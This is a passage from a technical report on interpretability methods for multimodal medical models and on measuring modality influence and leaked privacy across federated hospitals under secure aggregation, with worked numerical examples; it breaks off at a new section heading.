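A deletion test hides the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input, restores those features first and measures how quickly the score rises. Baniecki and colleagues extended both tests to pairs. For each number of visible features, they use the explanation to predict which set of that size will give the highest score and which the lowest, then run the model on both sets.

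FIxLIP, the paper's own method, did better on these tests than methods that score single features. XCLIP, which scores only pairs of features that cross modalities, did poorly, although it had the best result (0.92) in the four-photograph test. It can link words to objects, but it predicts the total score badly because it leaves out what each feature contributes by itself. An auditor who wants to know what drives a diagnosis needs both the individual and the cross-modal effects.

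FIxLIP also reduces the computation needed for sampling. CLIP encodes images and captions separately, so Baniecki and colleagues can encode about 1,450 masked versions of each and compare every masked image with every masked caption, which gives about two million scores. This made running the model up to 20 times faster. The same approach would work for the pneumonia model if it processes X-rays and reports separately until the fusion module.

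The results of deletion tests, like modality scores, depend on what replaces the hidden features. Suppose a model outputs $3a+b$ and its input is $a=0.1$ and $b=2$. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for $a$ and by 2 for $b$, so an explanation that ranks $b$ first scores better. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to each feature in turn, the output changes three times as much for $a$ as for $b$, which favors an explanation that ranks $a$ first.

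*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that this reversal occurs for linear models in general. It also found that the choice of replacement changed the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods on a standard image classifier. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement because the choice can affect the results, and an auditor should do at least that. FIxLIP also has an advantage in this test, because it was fitted to predict the model's scores on masked inputs and the test masks inputs too.

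Another check compares an explanation with the pairs of features that people expect to interact. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) extends methods that score single features so that they score pairs, and tests them on text prompts with two to four labelled pairs. An explanation can score well on such a test by matching human reasoning that the model doesn't use.

### A fusion module designed for explanation

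*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself to make its interactions easier to find. The fusion module contains several small networks, called experts. Some specialise in information unique to one modality, one in synergy and one in redundancy, and the module takes a weighted average of their predictions. A federation would have to adopt this design before training.

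To explain a prediction, the method ranks the features in each modality by combining attention with gradients, then forms pairs from the top-ranked ones. It estimates the Shapley interaction index for pairs in the synergy expert, with only four random groups per pair. For the redundancy expert it uses a different score. Let $g_u$, $g_v$ and $g_{uv}$ be the gains from restoring feature $u$, feature $v$ or both, and let $g_{\max}$ be the larger of $g_u$ and $g_v$. With averages taken over the sampled groups, the score is

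$$R=\frac{\text{average of }\max(0,\min(g_{uv},g_{\max}))}{1+\text{average of }|g_{uv}-g_{\max}|}.$$

Kim and colleagues intend the score $R$ to be high when either feature can replace the other. If each feature gains 0.3 alone and the two together also gain 0.3, then $R=0.3$. If $u$ gains 0.3 alone and $v$ is useless, the two together still gain 0.3 and $R$ is again 0.3. $R$ therefore cannot show whether $v$ can replace $u$ or is irrelevant, but the interaction index can, because it is −0.3 in the first case and zero in the second.

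Kim and colleagues checked the pairs by masking 5% of them. On a task that predicts film genres from posters and plot summaries, masking random pairs lowered the F1 score from 0.679 to 0.570, and masking the top synergy pairs lowered it to 0.560. On a task that detects hateful tweets, the synergy ranking was no better than random selection, since both lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.680. The redundancy ranking beat random selection on both tasks, but by only 0.01 to 0.02.

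Even these small differences may not come from interactions. Twenty pairs can involve as few as 9 different features (4 words and 5 patches) or as many as 40, so masking equal numbers of pairs can remove very different amounts of input. The method also masks the encoders' outputs rather than the original words. The output for "scar" contains information from the surrounding sentence, and the outputs for the other words contain information about "scar", so masking one output does not fully remove the word.

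### Models that act over time

When a model controls a robot, hiding an input changes the robot's next movement and therefore what its cameras record. Kim and Park (2026) account for this in *IMPACT-VLA* by rerunning the whole task after every change. They studied a model that completes 30 simulated tasks using two cameras, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction.

Their method divides a successful run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change markedly. Each player in the game is one modality in one phase, such as the wrist camera during the approach. If a player is absent, the method replaces that input with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction. The value of a group of players is the probability that the robot completes the task when only those players are present. Five phases and four modalities give 20 players, and sampling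 128 orderings of them requires 2,688 runs per task.

The most important modality changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, a change that a single total for the whole task would hide. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most early, and the wrist camera and the robot's position became more important later.

Kim and Park first tested the sampling on artificial games with planted interactions and known Shapley values. With 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03. This shows the sampling is accurate, but not that an average image is a sensible way to remove a camera. When they tried grey, blurred and noisy images instead, the rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

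They also ran deletion tests on the simulated robot. Removing the inputs that IMPACT-VLA ranked highest did more damage (0.81 on their scale) than removing those that most affected the robot's immediate movement (0.67) or random ones (0.28). However, ranking inputs by removing one at a time and rerunning the task worked almost as well, at 0.78. IMPACT-VLA had a clearer advantage on insertion, scoring 0.104 against 0.017, although both scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with only a few inputs.

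Kim and Park looked for interactions across time by measuring whether an input in one phase changed the value of an input in a later phase. They selected the strongest pairs in one set of runs and measured them again in another. In the new runs, positive interactions averaged +0.182, negative ones −0.066, and control pairs +0.006, so the positive ones were more reliable. They also report that in pairs with a negative interaction, later inputs became 3.3 times as valuable when the earlier input was missing. This partly follows from how they chose the pairs, because a negative interaction means that the later input is worth more without the earlier one.

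The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same point. A hospital could use the simpler tools for a model that reads one X-ray and one report. But if the model also chose the next test, past records would not show what a different test would have found.

### Probing and activation patching

An auditor with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can look for where the model combines the modalities. Much of the research on this concerns vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of tokens and process them together with the text tokens. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* concludes that methods developed for text models can be extended to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments.

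Probing trains a simple classifier to read a fact from a model's activations. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, probed ten vision-language models that sometimes call a blue banana yellow. The probes detected the true colour from an early layer with a score above 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They worked almost equally well whether or not the model then answered correctly. When the models answered wrongly, they had encoded the colour but did not use it, so a successful probe does not show that the information affected the answer.

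Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The auditor runs the model on a normal ("clean") input and on a corrupted one, then runs the corrupted input again with one component's activation copied from the clean run. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the effect of component $C$ in layer $L$ is

$$\text{IE}(L,C)=\Delta_{\text{patched}}(L,C)-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}},$$

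where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. If $\Delta$ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the component restores 1.5 of the 3 points lost. Every component requires another run of the model, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. In *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), testing the individual attention heads of one model took 12,600 runs.

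Patching only the last token, where the model produces its answer, is what researchers usually do with text models, but it does not work well with multimodal ones. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Patching the last token changed the answer from blue to yellow in at most 1% of cases, while patching all tokens did so in 60% to 84%.

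The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing every token's activation with the one from the yellow-banana run gives the later layers exactly the input they had in that run. The model should therefore give the same answer whichever layer the auditor patches. Comparing image tokens with text tokens is more informative. Patching only the image tokens had nearly the full effect in most models, and patching only the text tokens had almost none, so the colour information was still in the image tokens at that depth.

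*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information took a different route for questions about how objects are related, moving from image tokens to text tokens and then to the last token. This may explain why *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) treats the last token as the best place to patch, since the result should depend on whether the information has reached that token yet.

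Models also differ in where the processing happens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a few attention heads were mostly responsible for locating objects, but they were in the early to middle layers of one model and the middle to late layers of another. An auditor can therefore reuse the method on a new model, but has to identify the important components again.

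Patching components one at a time can also miss those that jointly produce a behaviour. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), patching any single attention head in the image encoder had little effect, but patching the encoder's whole output restored 98% to 100% of the original behaviour.

The opposite error occurs when a patch carries over the other run's answer. *Encoded but Disconnected* guards against this by copying activations from an example with a different correct answer. The patch counts as a success only if the model then gives the right answer for its own input, which cannot have been copied from the other example.

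It would help to test patching on a model whose internal circuit is already known. The survey describes such circuits for text models but lists similar work on multimodal language models as a gap. The components in *Dual-Pathway Circuits* cannot fill this gap because that paper used patching to look for them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations into features that people can name. It rewrites each activation $h$ as a longer list $z$ in which only a few entries are active, then reconstructs $h$ from that list. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the form

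$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries, and training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$. The hope is that each entry stands for one concept, such as a chest tube.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, which writes reports from chest X-rays. A language model described each of the 16,384 features, then used the description to predict when the feature would be active. The predictions scored above 0.75 for only 1.8% of features, and below 0.5, the level of guessing, for 46%. The clear features included ones for chest tubes and calcification of the aorta, but also one for the word "however".

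The language model that wrote the descriptions saw only text, so it could have missed features that depend on the image. The autoencoder also needed a lot of data. Bouzid and colleagues trained it on 158,555 studies from MAIRA-2's training data, far more than the three hospitals have together.

Multimodal models are also harder to interpret because they can represent the same concept differently in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, compared how CLIP and similar models represent 65 kinds of object in images and in captions. The image and caption directions for the same concept had an average cosine distance of 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. An autoencoder trained on both modalities therefore tends to give "pneumonia" in an X-ray and "pneumonia" in a report separate features, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model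 doesn't connect them. Lee and colleagues instead train one autoencoder per modality and then match features that are active on the same image-caption pairs.

Changing a feature and observing the output is a stronger test than describing the feature. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues strengthened 50 visual features and weakened 50 linked to prior expectations. In their best case, this corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 wrong. The changes worked in an early layer but had almost no effect in the layer where the visual answer overtook the expected one. When Bouzid and colleagues changed features in MAIRA-2, some changes had the intended effect on the reports, while others altered unrelated content or did nothing.

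### What access each tool needs

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces a prediction through such features to the training examples, words and image patches that influenced it. It is the only tool in the table that requires the model's training records.

| Tool | Access to the model | Data and other needs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP and FIxLIP | queries that return scores | records with both modalities |
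| Deletion and insertion tests | queries that return scores | records and at least two kinds of replacement |
| IMPACT-VLA | queries | a simulator that can restart |
| Saliency maps | gradients, or queries for masking methods | records |
| Attention maps | activations | records |
| Feature-level interactions | gradients and activations | a special fusion module, chosen before training |
| Probing | activations | records labelled with the fact to detect |
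| Activation patching | activations, with permission to change them | matched pairs of inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | activations | a very large set of records |
| *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* | gradients and activations | training records |

A hospital that has the finished model, or an auditor who has a probe set, can run most of these tools even under secure aggregation.

A probe set for these tools needs enough X-rays and reports, and it also needs to include the combinations of findings that will occur when the model is in use. If a combination occurs in 1% of patients, a random set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. The auditor should add rare combinations and cases where the X-ray and the report disagree, because when they agree it is hard to tell which one the model used.

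The records should also be real where possible. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, two of three model families used text tokens to locate objects in natural images but not in synthetic ones. A test on artificial X-rays could likewise reveal a mechanism that the model doesn't use on real ones.

Report length, writing style and scanner type should vary in the probe set as they do across the hospitals, since explanations of the same model may differ from one hospital to another. But only hospital A has matched pairs of X-rays and reports, so a probe set drawn from the federation's own records can't show how the model would combine the two for patients at B or C.

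## Measuring modality influence across hidden clients

An auditor with a probe set can measure how much the finished pneumonia model relies on X-rays. The result doesn't show which hospitals' training produced that reliance, or whether it is equally strong for each hospital's patients. Answering both questions requires a grid of scores, with a row for each hospital and a column for each modality. Under secure aggregation, each hospital can compute its own row, but nobody sees the whole grid.

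### The grid for a single neuron

The example of a single linear neuron in the fusion module shows how much stays hidden. The derivation is original to this report and adds modalities to TraceFL's split by client.

Let $\mathbf z_m$ be the numbers that the encoder for modality $m$ produces from a probe record. Let $\mathbf w_{k,m}$ be the weights that client $k$'s version of the neuron gives to those numbers, and $p_k$ the client's share in the average. The shared neuron then computes

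$$o=\sum_{k}\sum_{m}p_k\,\mathbf w_{k,m}\cdot\mathbf z_m .$$

Each term is one cell of the grid. Adding up a column gives $\bar{\mathbf w}_m\cdot\mathbf z_m$, where $\bar{\mathbf w}_m$ contains the averaged weights of the final model. Anyone with the final model and the probe record can calculate this total. Client $k$ also knows its own weights and its share, so it can calculate its own row.

Suppose for now that all three hospitals hold both modalities, and take the neuron from the TraceFL example. Its input of 2 comes from the X-ray encoder and its input of 1 from the report encoder. The grid on the left uses the hospitals' original weights. The grid on the right uses the same weights for B, but changes A's to (0.45, 1.0) and C's to (0.38, 0.04).

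| Hospital | Left grid, X-ray | Left grid, report | Right grid, X-ray | Right grid, report | Row total in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Hospital A's weights supply 58% of the X-ray effect in the left grid and 71% of the report effect in the right grid. All the totals agree, and hospital B's row is the same in both grids, so B could not tell the grids apart even if the other hospitals announced their row totals. More probe records would not help the auditor, because both grids come from the same averaged weights of 0.31 and 0.28.

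The grid hides less when hospitals lack modalities. Hospital B has no reports, and hospital C has no X-rays. If missing inputs enter the fusion module as zeros, ordinary training leaves B's report weights and C's X-ray weights unchanged, so only four cells in a grid calculated from the updates can differ from zero. Hospital A knows two of them and can find the other two by subtracting its own row from the column totals.

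The output of a nonlinear layer can't always be written as a sum of separate contributions from each modality. For example, suppose a neuron receives one input from each of two modalities and outputs $\max(0, z_1+z_2-1)$. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is then set to 0, so dividing the output between the modalities requires a further rule such as the Shapley value.

When layers are stacked, the output can no longer be split between clients, even if the layers are linear. Suppose two clients with equal shares train a model that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$. One client learns $u=2$ and $v=0$, and the other learns $u=0$ and $v=2$. Each client's own model always outputs zero, but the averaged model has $u=v=1$ and returns its input unchanged. The whole output comes from combining one client's first layer with the other's second layer, so it doesn't belong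 in either client's row. The single-neuron formula also takes the encoders' outputs as given, as TraceFL does.

Once a model is trained, a more practical grid records how much it relies on each modality for each hospital's patients. Each hospital has the model and its own records, so it can measure its row under any of the definitions of influence given earlier. The hospitals can then combine their rows by secure aggregation, but the combined scores need careful interpretation.

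### Averages and opposite clients

Two clients that rely on opposite modalities can have the same average scores as two clients that rely on both equally. In the table, each pair gives a client's scores for X-ray and report.

| Case | Client 1 | Client 2 | Average | Sum of squares, each modality | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0 |
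| Alike | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One-sided | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Secure aggregation can separate these cases if each client submits its scores and their squares. The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance between clients, which is 0.04 in the opposite case and zero when the clients are alike. Separating the opposite case from the one-sided one also requires each client to submit the product of its two scores.

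The hospitals could learn from these sums that they differ, but not which hospital depends on X-rays. Each hospital can still compare its own row with the average to see whether it is unusual.

### Information that never varies within a hospital

Hospitals can measure how much part of a record influences a model by swapping that part between patients and checking how much the predictions change. Suppose every report at hospital A has the heading "intensive care" and every report at hospital B has "outpatient clinic". Pneumonia is more common in intensive care, so the model has learned to output a pneumonia probability of 0.6 for the first heading and 0.2 for the second, ignoring everything else. If each hospital swaps headings only between its own patients, no prediction changes. Both hospitals would find that the heading has no influence, although it determines every prediction.

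The variance of the model's output shows what the local measurements miss:

$$\text{pooled variance}=\text{average variance within hospitals}+\text{variance between hospital averages}$$

If the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, the variance within hospitals is zero and the variance between them is 0.04. Swapping records within a hospital can only detect variation within that hospital, so it would also miss a scanner mark that appears on all of one hospital's X-rays.

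If a model adds up a separate contribution from each modality, secure aggregation can recover the pooled variance of a modality's contributions. Each hospital submits its number of patients, the sum of the contributions and the sum of their squares. In the example, the two hospitals have one patient each, and the contributions sum to 0.8 and their squares to 0.40, so the variance is $0.40/2-(0.8/2)^2=0.04$.

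This shortcut fails when modalities interact, because the model no longer has a separate contribution for each one. The hospitals would then need common reference records, such as a public probe set. But records from elsewhere can create combinations that don't occur at any hospital, such as an intensive-care heading with a healthy outpatient's X-ray, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real patients' data.

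### Missing and faulty modalities

A modality can have a low influence score because the model relies little on it or because few patients have it. Suppose an X-ray has an influence of 0.3 whenever a patient has one. If 90% of one hospital's patients and 10% of another's have X-rays, and both hospitals count a missing X-ray as zero influence, they will report averages of 0.27 and 0.03, even though the model uses X-rays the same way at both. Reporting the share of patients with X-rays separately from the average influence among those patients would avoid this confusion.

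The availability of a modality also affects what the model learns. In *Incongruent Multimodal Federated Learning for Medical Vision and Language-based Multi-label Disease Detection*, Saha, Mishra and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays and reports from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and Open-I. They divided each collection among four simulated hospitals and removed the reports from some of the hospitals. The table shows accuracy, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, for an even split of diagnoses and a very uneven one ($\alpha=0.1$).

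| Hospitals with reports | MIMIC-CXR, even | MIMIC-CXR, uneven | Open-I, even | Open-I, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 84.4 |
| 3 | 96.4 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 94.5 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| 0 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 66.9 | 75.2 |

On the uneven split of MIMIC-CXR, removing the reports from all four hospitals lowered performance by 5.0 points, but removing them from only one lowered it by 19.3. An auditor who compared reports at all four hospitals with reports at none would conclude that reports help a little. Comparing reports at three hospitals with reports at none would suggest that they do serious harm. The reports had the same kind of content in both comparisons, so the difference reflects how the federation handled hospitals that lacked them.

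Part of the damage may come from the architecture. Saha and colleagues used one transformer for both modalities and replaced missing reports with padding. When words and image patches could attend to each other freely, the score with one report-holding hospital rose from 70.1 to 76.1, still far below the image-only model's score. The exact differences on Open-I deserve less weight, because that collection is small and its image-only score was oddly higher on the uneven split than on the even one.

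A federation can try to correct for missing modalities statistically. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* divides each modality's contribution by the estimated probability that the patient would have that modality, then adds up the results. If half of similar patients have an X-ray, its contribution counts double for those who have one and zero for the others, so the average is the same as if everyone had one.

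The correction assumes that, among patients at the same hospital with the same baseline information, having an X-ray is unrelated to what it would show. Doctors may break this assumption by ordering X-rays for the patients who look sickest. The correction also makes scores for single patients harder to interpret. An X-ray contribution of 0.3 becomes 0.6 for a patient who has one, and part of that 0.6 exists only because other patients lack X-rays. In the method's experiments, any probability below 0.08 is raised to 0.08, so the correction can multiply a contribution by at most 12.5.

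A modality may also be present but too noisy to use. *Mitigating Modality Quantity and Quality Imbalance in Multimodal Online Federated Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of marker for data from sensor networks, one for whether each record includes a modality and one for whether a client's data in that modality were of normal quality in a given round. The client can judge quality by monitoring its sensor. With such markers, a hospital could explain that its X-rays had little influence last month because a scanner was faulty.

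Their analysis also shows how a gap in one column of the grid can affect another. In the basic training procedure they set out to improve, the model learns only from records with every modality. A broken microphone would then reduce the number of images the model learns from, even though the camera worked.

### Fusion modules that stay with the clients

Some federations share the encoders but let each client keep its own fusion module. Suppose one hospital's module weights X-rays at 0.9 and reports at 0.1, and another's does the reverse. Averaging across the hospitals gives each modality a weight of 0.5, which describes neither hospital's model. An auditor with only the shared encoders can't measure how much each modality influences the final diagnosis.

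Yuan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Multimodal Federated Learning*, describe a system of this kind, called MFedMC. It measures modality influence in order to reduce the amount of data that clients upload. In each round:

1. Each client trains one encoder per modality to predict the label directly.
2. It trains a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to combine the encoders' predictions.
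3. It calculates the Shapley value of each encoder's prediction within the forest and ignores the sign.
4. It uploads the encoders with the highest priority, and the server picks the clients whose encoders have the lowest error on their own data.
5. The server averages the chosen encoders and returns them, and each client retrains its forest to fit them.

The priority of modality $m$ combines three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1:

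$$P_m=\alpha_s\,\tilde\varphi_m+\alpha_c\,(1-\tilde s_m)+\alpha_r\,\tilde T_m$$

Here $\tilde\varphi_m$ is the rescaled Shapley value, $\tilde s_m$ is the encoder size, and $\tilde T_m$ is the time since the client last uploaded the encoder. The three weights sum to 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested MFedMC on recordings of nine people doing kitchen tasks with six wearable sensors. When each client uploaded one encoder per round, the system needed 3.0 megabytes of uploads to reach 85% accuracy with the three weights equal, and 19.5 megabytes when clients chose encoders by Shapley value alone. Yuan and colleagues explain that an influential encoder gets uploaded, improves through averaging and becomes even more influential, while the others fall behind.

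This feedback makes the Shapley values hard to interpret as explanations. On average across clients, eye tracking had the most influence early in training and body tracking had more later. A model may learn faster from some sensors than from others, but the clients' choice of uploads also contributed to this pattern.

The rescaled scores aren't comparable between clients either, because rescaling sets each client's highest Shapley value to 1 and its lowest to 0. For a client with two modalities, Shapley values of 0.31 and 0.30 become 1 and 0, as do values of 0.60 and 0.05.

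The evidence that the Shapley values improve training is mixed. On phone motion data from 30 people, dropping them from the priority lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 57.5% under a fixed upload limit. In another test on the same data, with a tighter limit and the server selecting clients, choosing encoders at random gave 71.1% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the full method.

The estimates are rough. The main experiments calculated Shapley values using 50 of each client's records as the background sample, with an estimation error of 19.3%. A sample of 300 reduced the error to 10.9%. Both figures measure the error from sampling a client's own data, so they don't show how close the scores are to those from pooled data.

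### Ratios and client scores

Joint training can let the modality that is easiest to learn hold back the others. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Multimodal Federated Learning via Chained Modality Optimization*, try to prevent this with FedMChain, which trains one modality at a time. To check the result, they run the model with a single modality switched on and average its accuracy over all clients. If $\bar A_m$ is this average for modality $m$, the modality imbalance ratio is

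$$\text{MIR}=\frac{\max_m \bar A_m}{\min_m \bar A_m}.$$

A ratio of 1 means all modalities do equally well alone. On clips of actors expressing six emotions by voice and face, FedMChain had a ratio of 1.31, the lowest of the methods compared. Its accuracy was 58.4%, against 56.1% for the next best method. Without phased training, its accuracy fell to 55.0%.

The ratio can miss the imbalance it is meant to detect. Suppose one client's accuracy is 80% with sound alone and 40% with video alone, and another's is the reverse. Both modalities average 60%, so the ratio is 1, although each client has a twofold imbalance. This could easily happen in practice, since Zhang and colleagues report that the dominant modality varies across clients. Dividing the higher accuracy by the lower at each client and then averaging the ratios would give 2.

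Accuracy with one modality is also a poor measure of how the model combines modalities. A model that needs both, as in the exclusive-or example, has a ratio of 1 because its accuracy with either alone is no better than chance. And a hospital without X-rays has no images for testing the image branch.

The ratio needs only averages, so it could be calculated with secure aggregation. But secure aggregation would not work with FedMChain's training method, because the server groups clients by the direction of their individual updates. The method also keeps a separate shared model for each group, five in the main experiments, so an auditor would have to measure influence in each model.

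Two other systems for missing modalities score clients instead of modalities. *Enhancing Robustness to Missing Modalities through Clustered Federated Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MMiC, which uses scores to decide which clients take part in a round. The scores adapt the Banzhaf index, which is related to the Shapley value and counts how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. MMiC adds up the selected clients' accuracy improvements since the previous round and counts a client as pivotal if the total reaches a threshold only with that client included.

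Suppose three clients contribute gains of 3, 2 and −1 points and the threshold is 3. The total is 4. It would be 1 without the first client and 2 without the second, so both count as pivotal. The full Banzhaf index considers every possible group of clients, and the first client is pivotal in three groups and the second in one. MMiC saves computation by checking only the group that actually trained, but it therefore gives the two clients the same count.

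The count is also a poor sign of which modalities matter. A client may fail to improve because its images are missing, its patients are hard to diagnose, or its model was already good. The count does seem useful for selecting clients. When half of the clients had missing data, removing the count lowered accuracy on a food-recognition task from 90.1% to 87.3%. In a separate image-retrieval test, random selection needed 12 to 24 more rounds to match selection by the count.

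FedMobile, by Liu, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *FedMobile*, gives more weight to clients whose models do well on a dataset held by the server. Each client also trains a generator, a small network that produces substitute features for missing modalities. The server groups similar generators, calculates each group's Shapley value on its own dataset, and uses these values to combine the groups. For the clients' models it uses the weights

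$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k\,P_k\,\Delta L_k}{\sum_j n_j\,P_j\,\Delta L_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the client's number of records, $P_k$ is its model's accuracy on the server's data, and $\Delta L_k$ is how much lower its error is than that of the shared model. With equal numbers of records, accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4 and error reductions of 0.2 and 0.1 give the clients 80% and 20% of the weight.

A hospital's weight therefore depends heavily on the choice of server data. If that data contains few X-rays, a hospital with excellent X-rays may get little weight. The server also needs to see each client's individual model, which secure aggregation would hide.

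Removing the Shapley values from FedMobile lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points on four datasets but raised it from 75.8% to 82.7% on the fifth. Liu and colleagues still report that the system is more accurate than earlier methods when up to 90% of a modality's data are missing, so its performance may depend little on these values.

None of the papers on the four systems compares the scores with those that would be calculated from pooled data. Better training is a reasonable test of a method for choosing uploads or clients, but a score can improve training without measuring influence correctly.

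The hybrid method that corrects for missing modalities comes closer. It gives each modality one weight for the whole federation, essentially the size of that modality's coefficients divided by the total for all modalities. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* proves that each training step is identical to the one pooled data would produce, so the modality weights are identical too. The proof requires fixed features, a decision score that is a plain sum, and exact, synchronised calculations.

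Even so, identical weights may be a poor measure of influence. Recording a laboratory value in a unit that makes its numbers ten times larger can make its coefficient ten times smaller without changing the predictions. A single weight per modality also can't show differences between hospitals.

Researchers could test the securely combined scores directly by simulating a federation with public pairs of X-rays and reports. With full access to the simulated hospitals' data, they could calculate the complete grid and check how much of it the scores recover. They could include hospitals with opposite modality reliance, constant headings and missing modalities, since ordinary averages fail in those cases.

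### What a hospital reveals by sharing its scores

Modality scores can reveal private information even though they are only a few numbers. A score of zero may show that a hospital has no scanner. An attacker can use a high score to choose which modality to target when testing whether a patient's record was in the training data.

In MFedMC, a client's uploads reveal something about its Shapley values even if it never sends those values to the server. The server has a record of each encoder's size and when the client last uploaded it. If two encoders are equal in both respects, the one the client chooses to upload has the larger Shapley value.

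Frequent reports can expose individual patients' scores. Suppose hospital A reports an average X-ray influence of 0.4000 over 200 patients, then 0.4020 after adding one more, with the model unchanged. The new patient's score is $201\times0.4020-200\times0.4000$, or about 0.80.

Reporting a separate value for each probe record can expose a hospital's part of the model. If the X-ray encoder produces 256 numbers, the values a hospital reports for 256 sufficiently varied probe X-rays are enough to solve for all its weights in a linear neuron. Reporting only the average over the probe set reveals a single combination of those weights.

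Secure aggregation helps hide each client's score, but it helps less in a small federation. Suppose the three hospitals' X-ray scores sum to 0.7 and their squares to 0.25, and A's own score is 0.3. The other two scores must sum to 0.4 and their squares to 0.16, so one hospital has 0.4 and the other has 0. The sum of squares helps distinguish opposite clients from similar ones, but here it also lets A recover both values, leaving only the question of which hospital has which. If A already knows that C has no X-rays, it can calculate B's score from the plain sum alone.

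Differential privacy can protect patients with little loss of accuracy if the hospital reports its average score only once. If each patient's score lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of 200 patients changes the average by at most 0.005, and adding random noise with an average size of 0.005 is enough for $\varepsilon=1$. The noise protects only the report, and the model may still leak information separately.

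Reporting after each of 100 rounds requires much more noise to keep the same total $\varepsilon$. Under the simplest accounting, every report would need noise with an average size of 0.5, enough to obscure the score. With only three clients, protecting a whole hospital would require noise of about 0.33 even for one report, because replacing one hospital's score can change the average by that much.

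A hospital can also report false scores. For the linear neuron, this can be partly checked, because the cells in each column must add up to a total that anyone can calculate from the final model. If one hospital changes a number, the sum no longer matches, although the mismatch doesn't identify the hospital. Two hospitals that change their numbers by equal and opposite amounts would pass the check. Scores that hospitals measure on their own patients have no public total to compare with.

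## Combining explanations from many clients

A modality score measures how much the pneumonia model relies on X-rays, but a doctor usually wants to know which shadow or laboratory value led to a diagnosis. Different hospitals may explain the same prediction differently. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) calls this disagreement explanation drift. Nearly all the experiments on explanation drift used tables, images or text separately.

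### Why explanations differ

SHAP, a widely used explainer, calculates a Shapley value for each feature of a record. When a feature is absent from a group, SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background records, and each hospital normally uses its own. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, the value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $x_j$ its value in the record and $\mu_j$ its average in the background.

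Suppose a model computes a patient's score by adding the level of a blood marker to twice the size of a lung shadow, and a patient has a value of 1 for both.

| Background | Average shadow | Average marker | Credit to shadow | Credit to marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Hospital B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two hospitals give different main causes, and both are right. Large shadows are common at A, so this patient is unusual there because of the marker.

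Explanations can also differ because the explainer samples at random, because each hospital explains its own locally trained version of the model, or because each hospital averages over different patients. A single drift score mixes all these causes, but a federation can separate them by changing one thing at a time. If a hospital explains the same record twice with the same model and background data, any difference is noise in the explainer. If two hospitals then explain that record with the same model but their own background data, the extra difference comes from their populations.

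### Averaging explanations of one record

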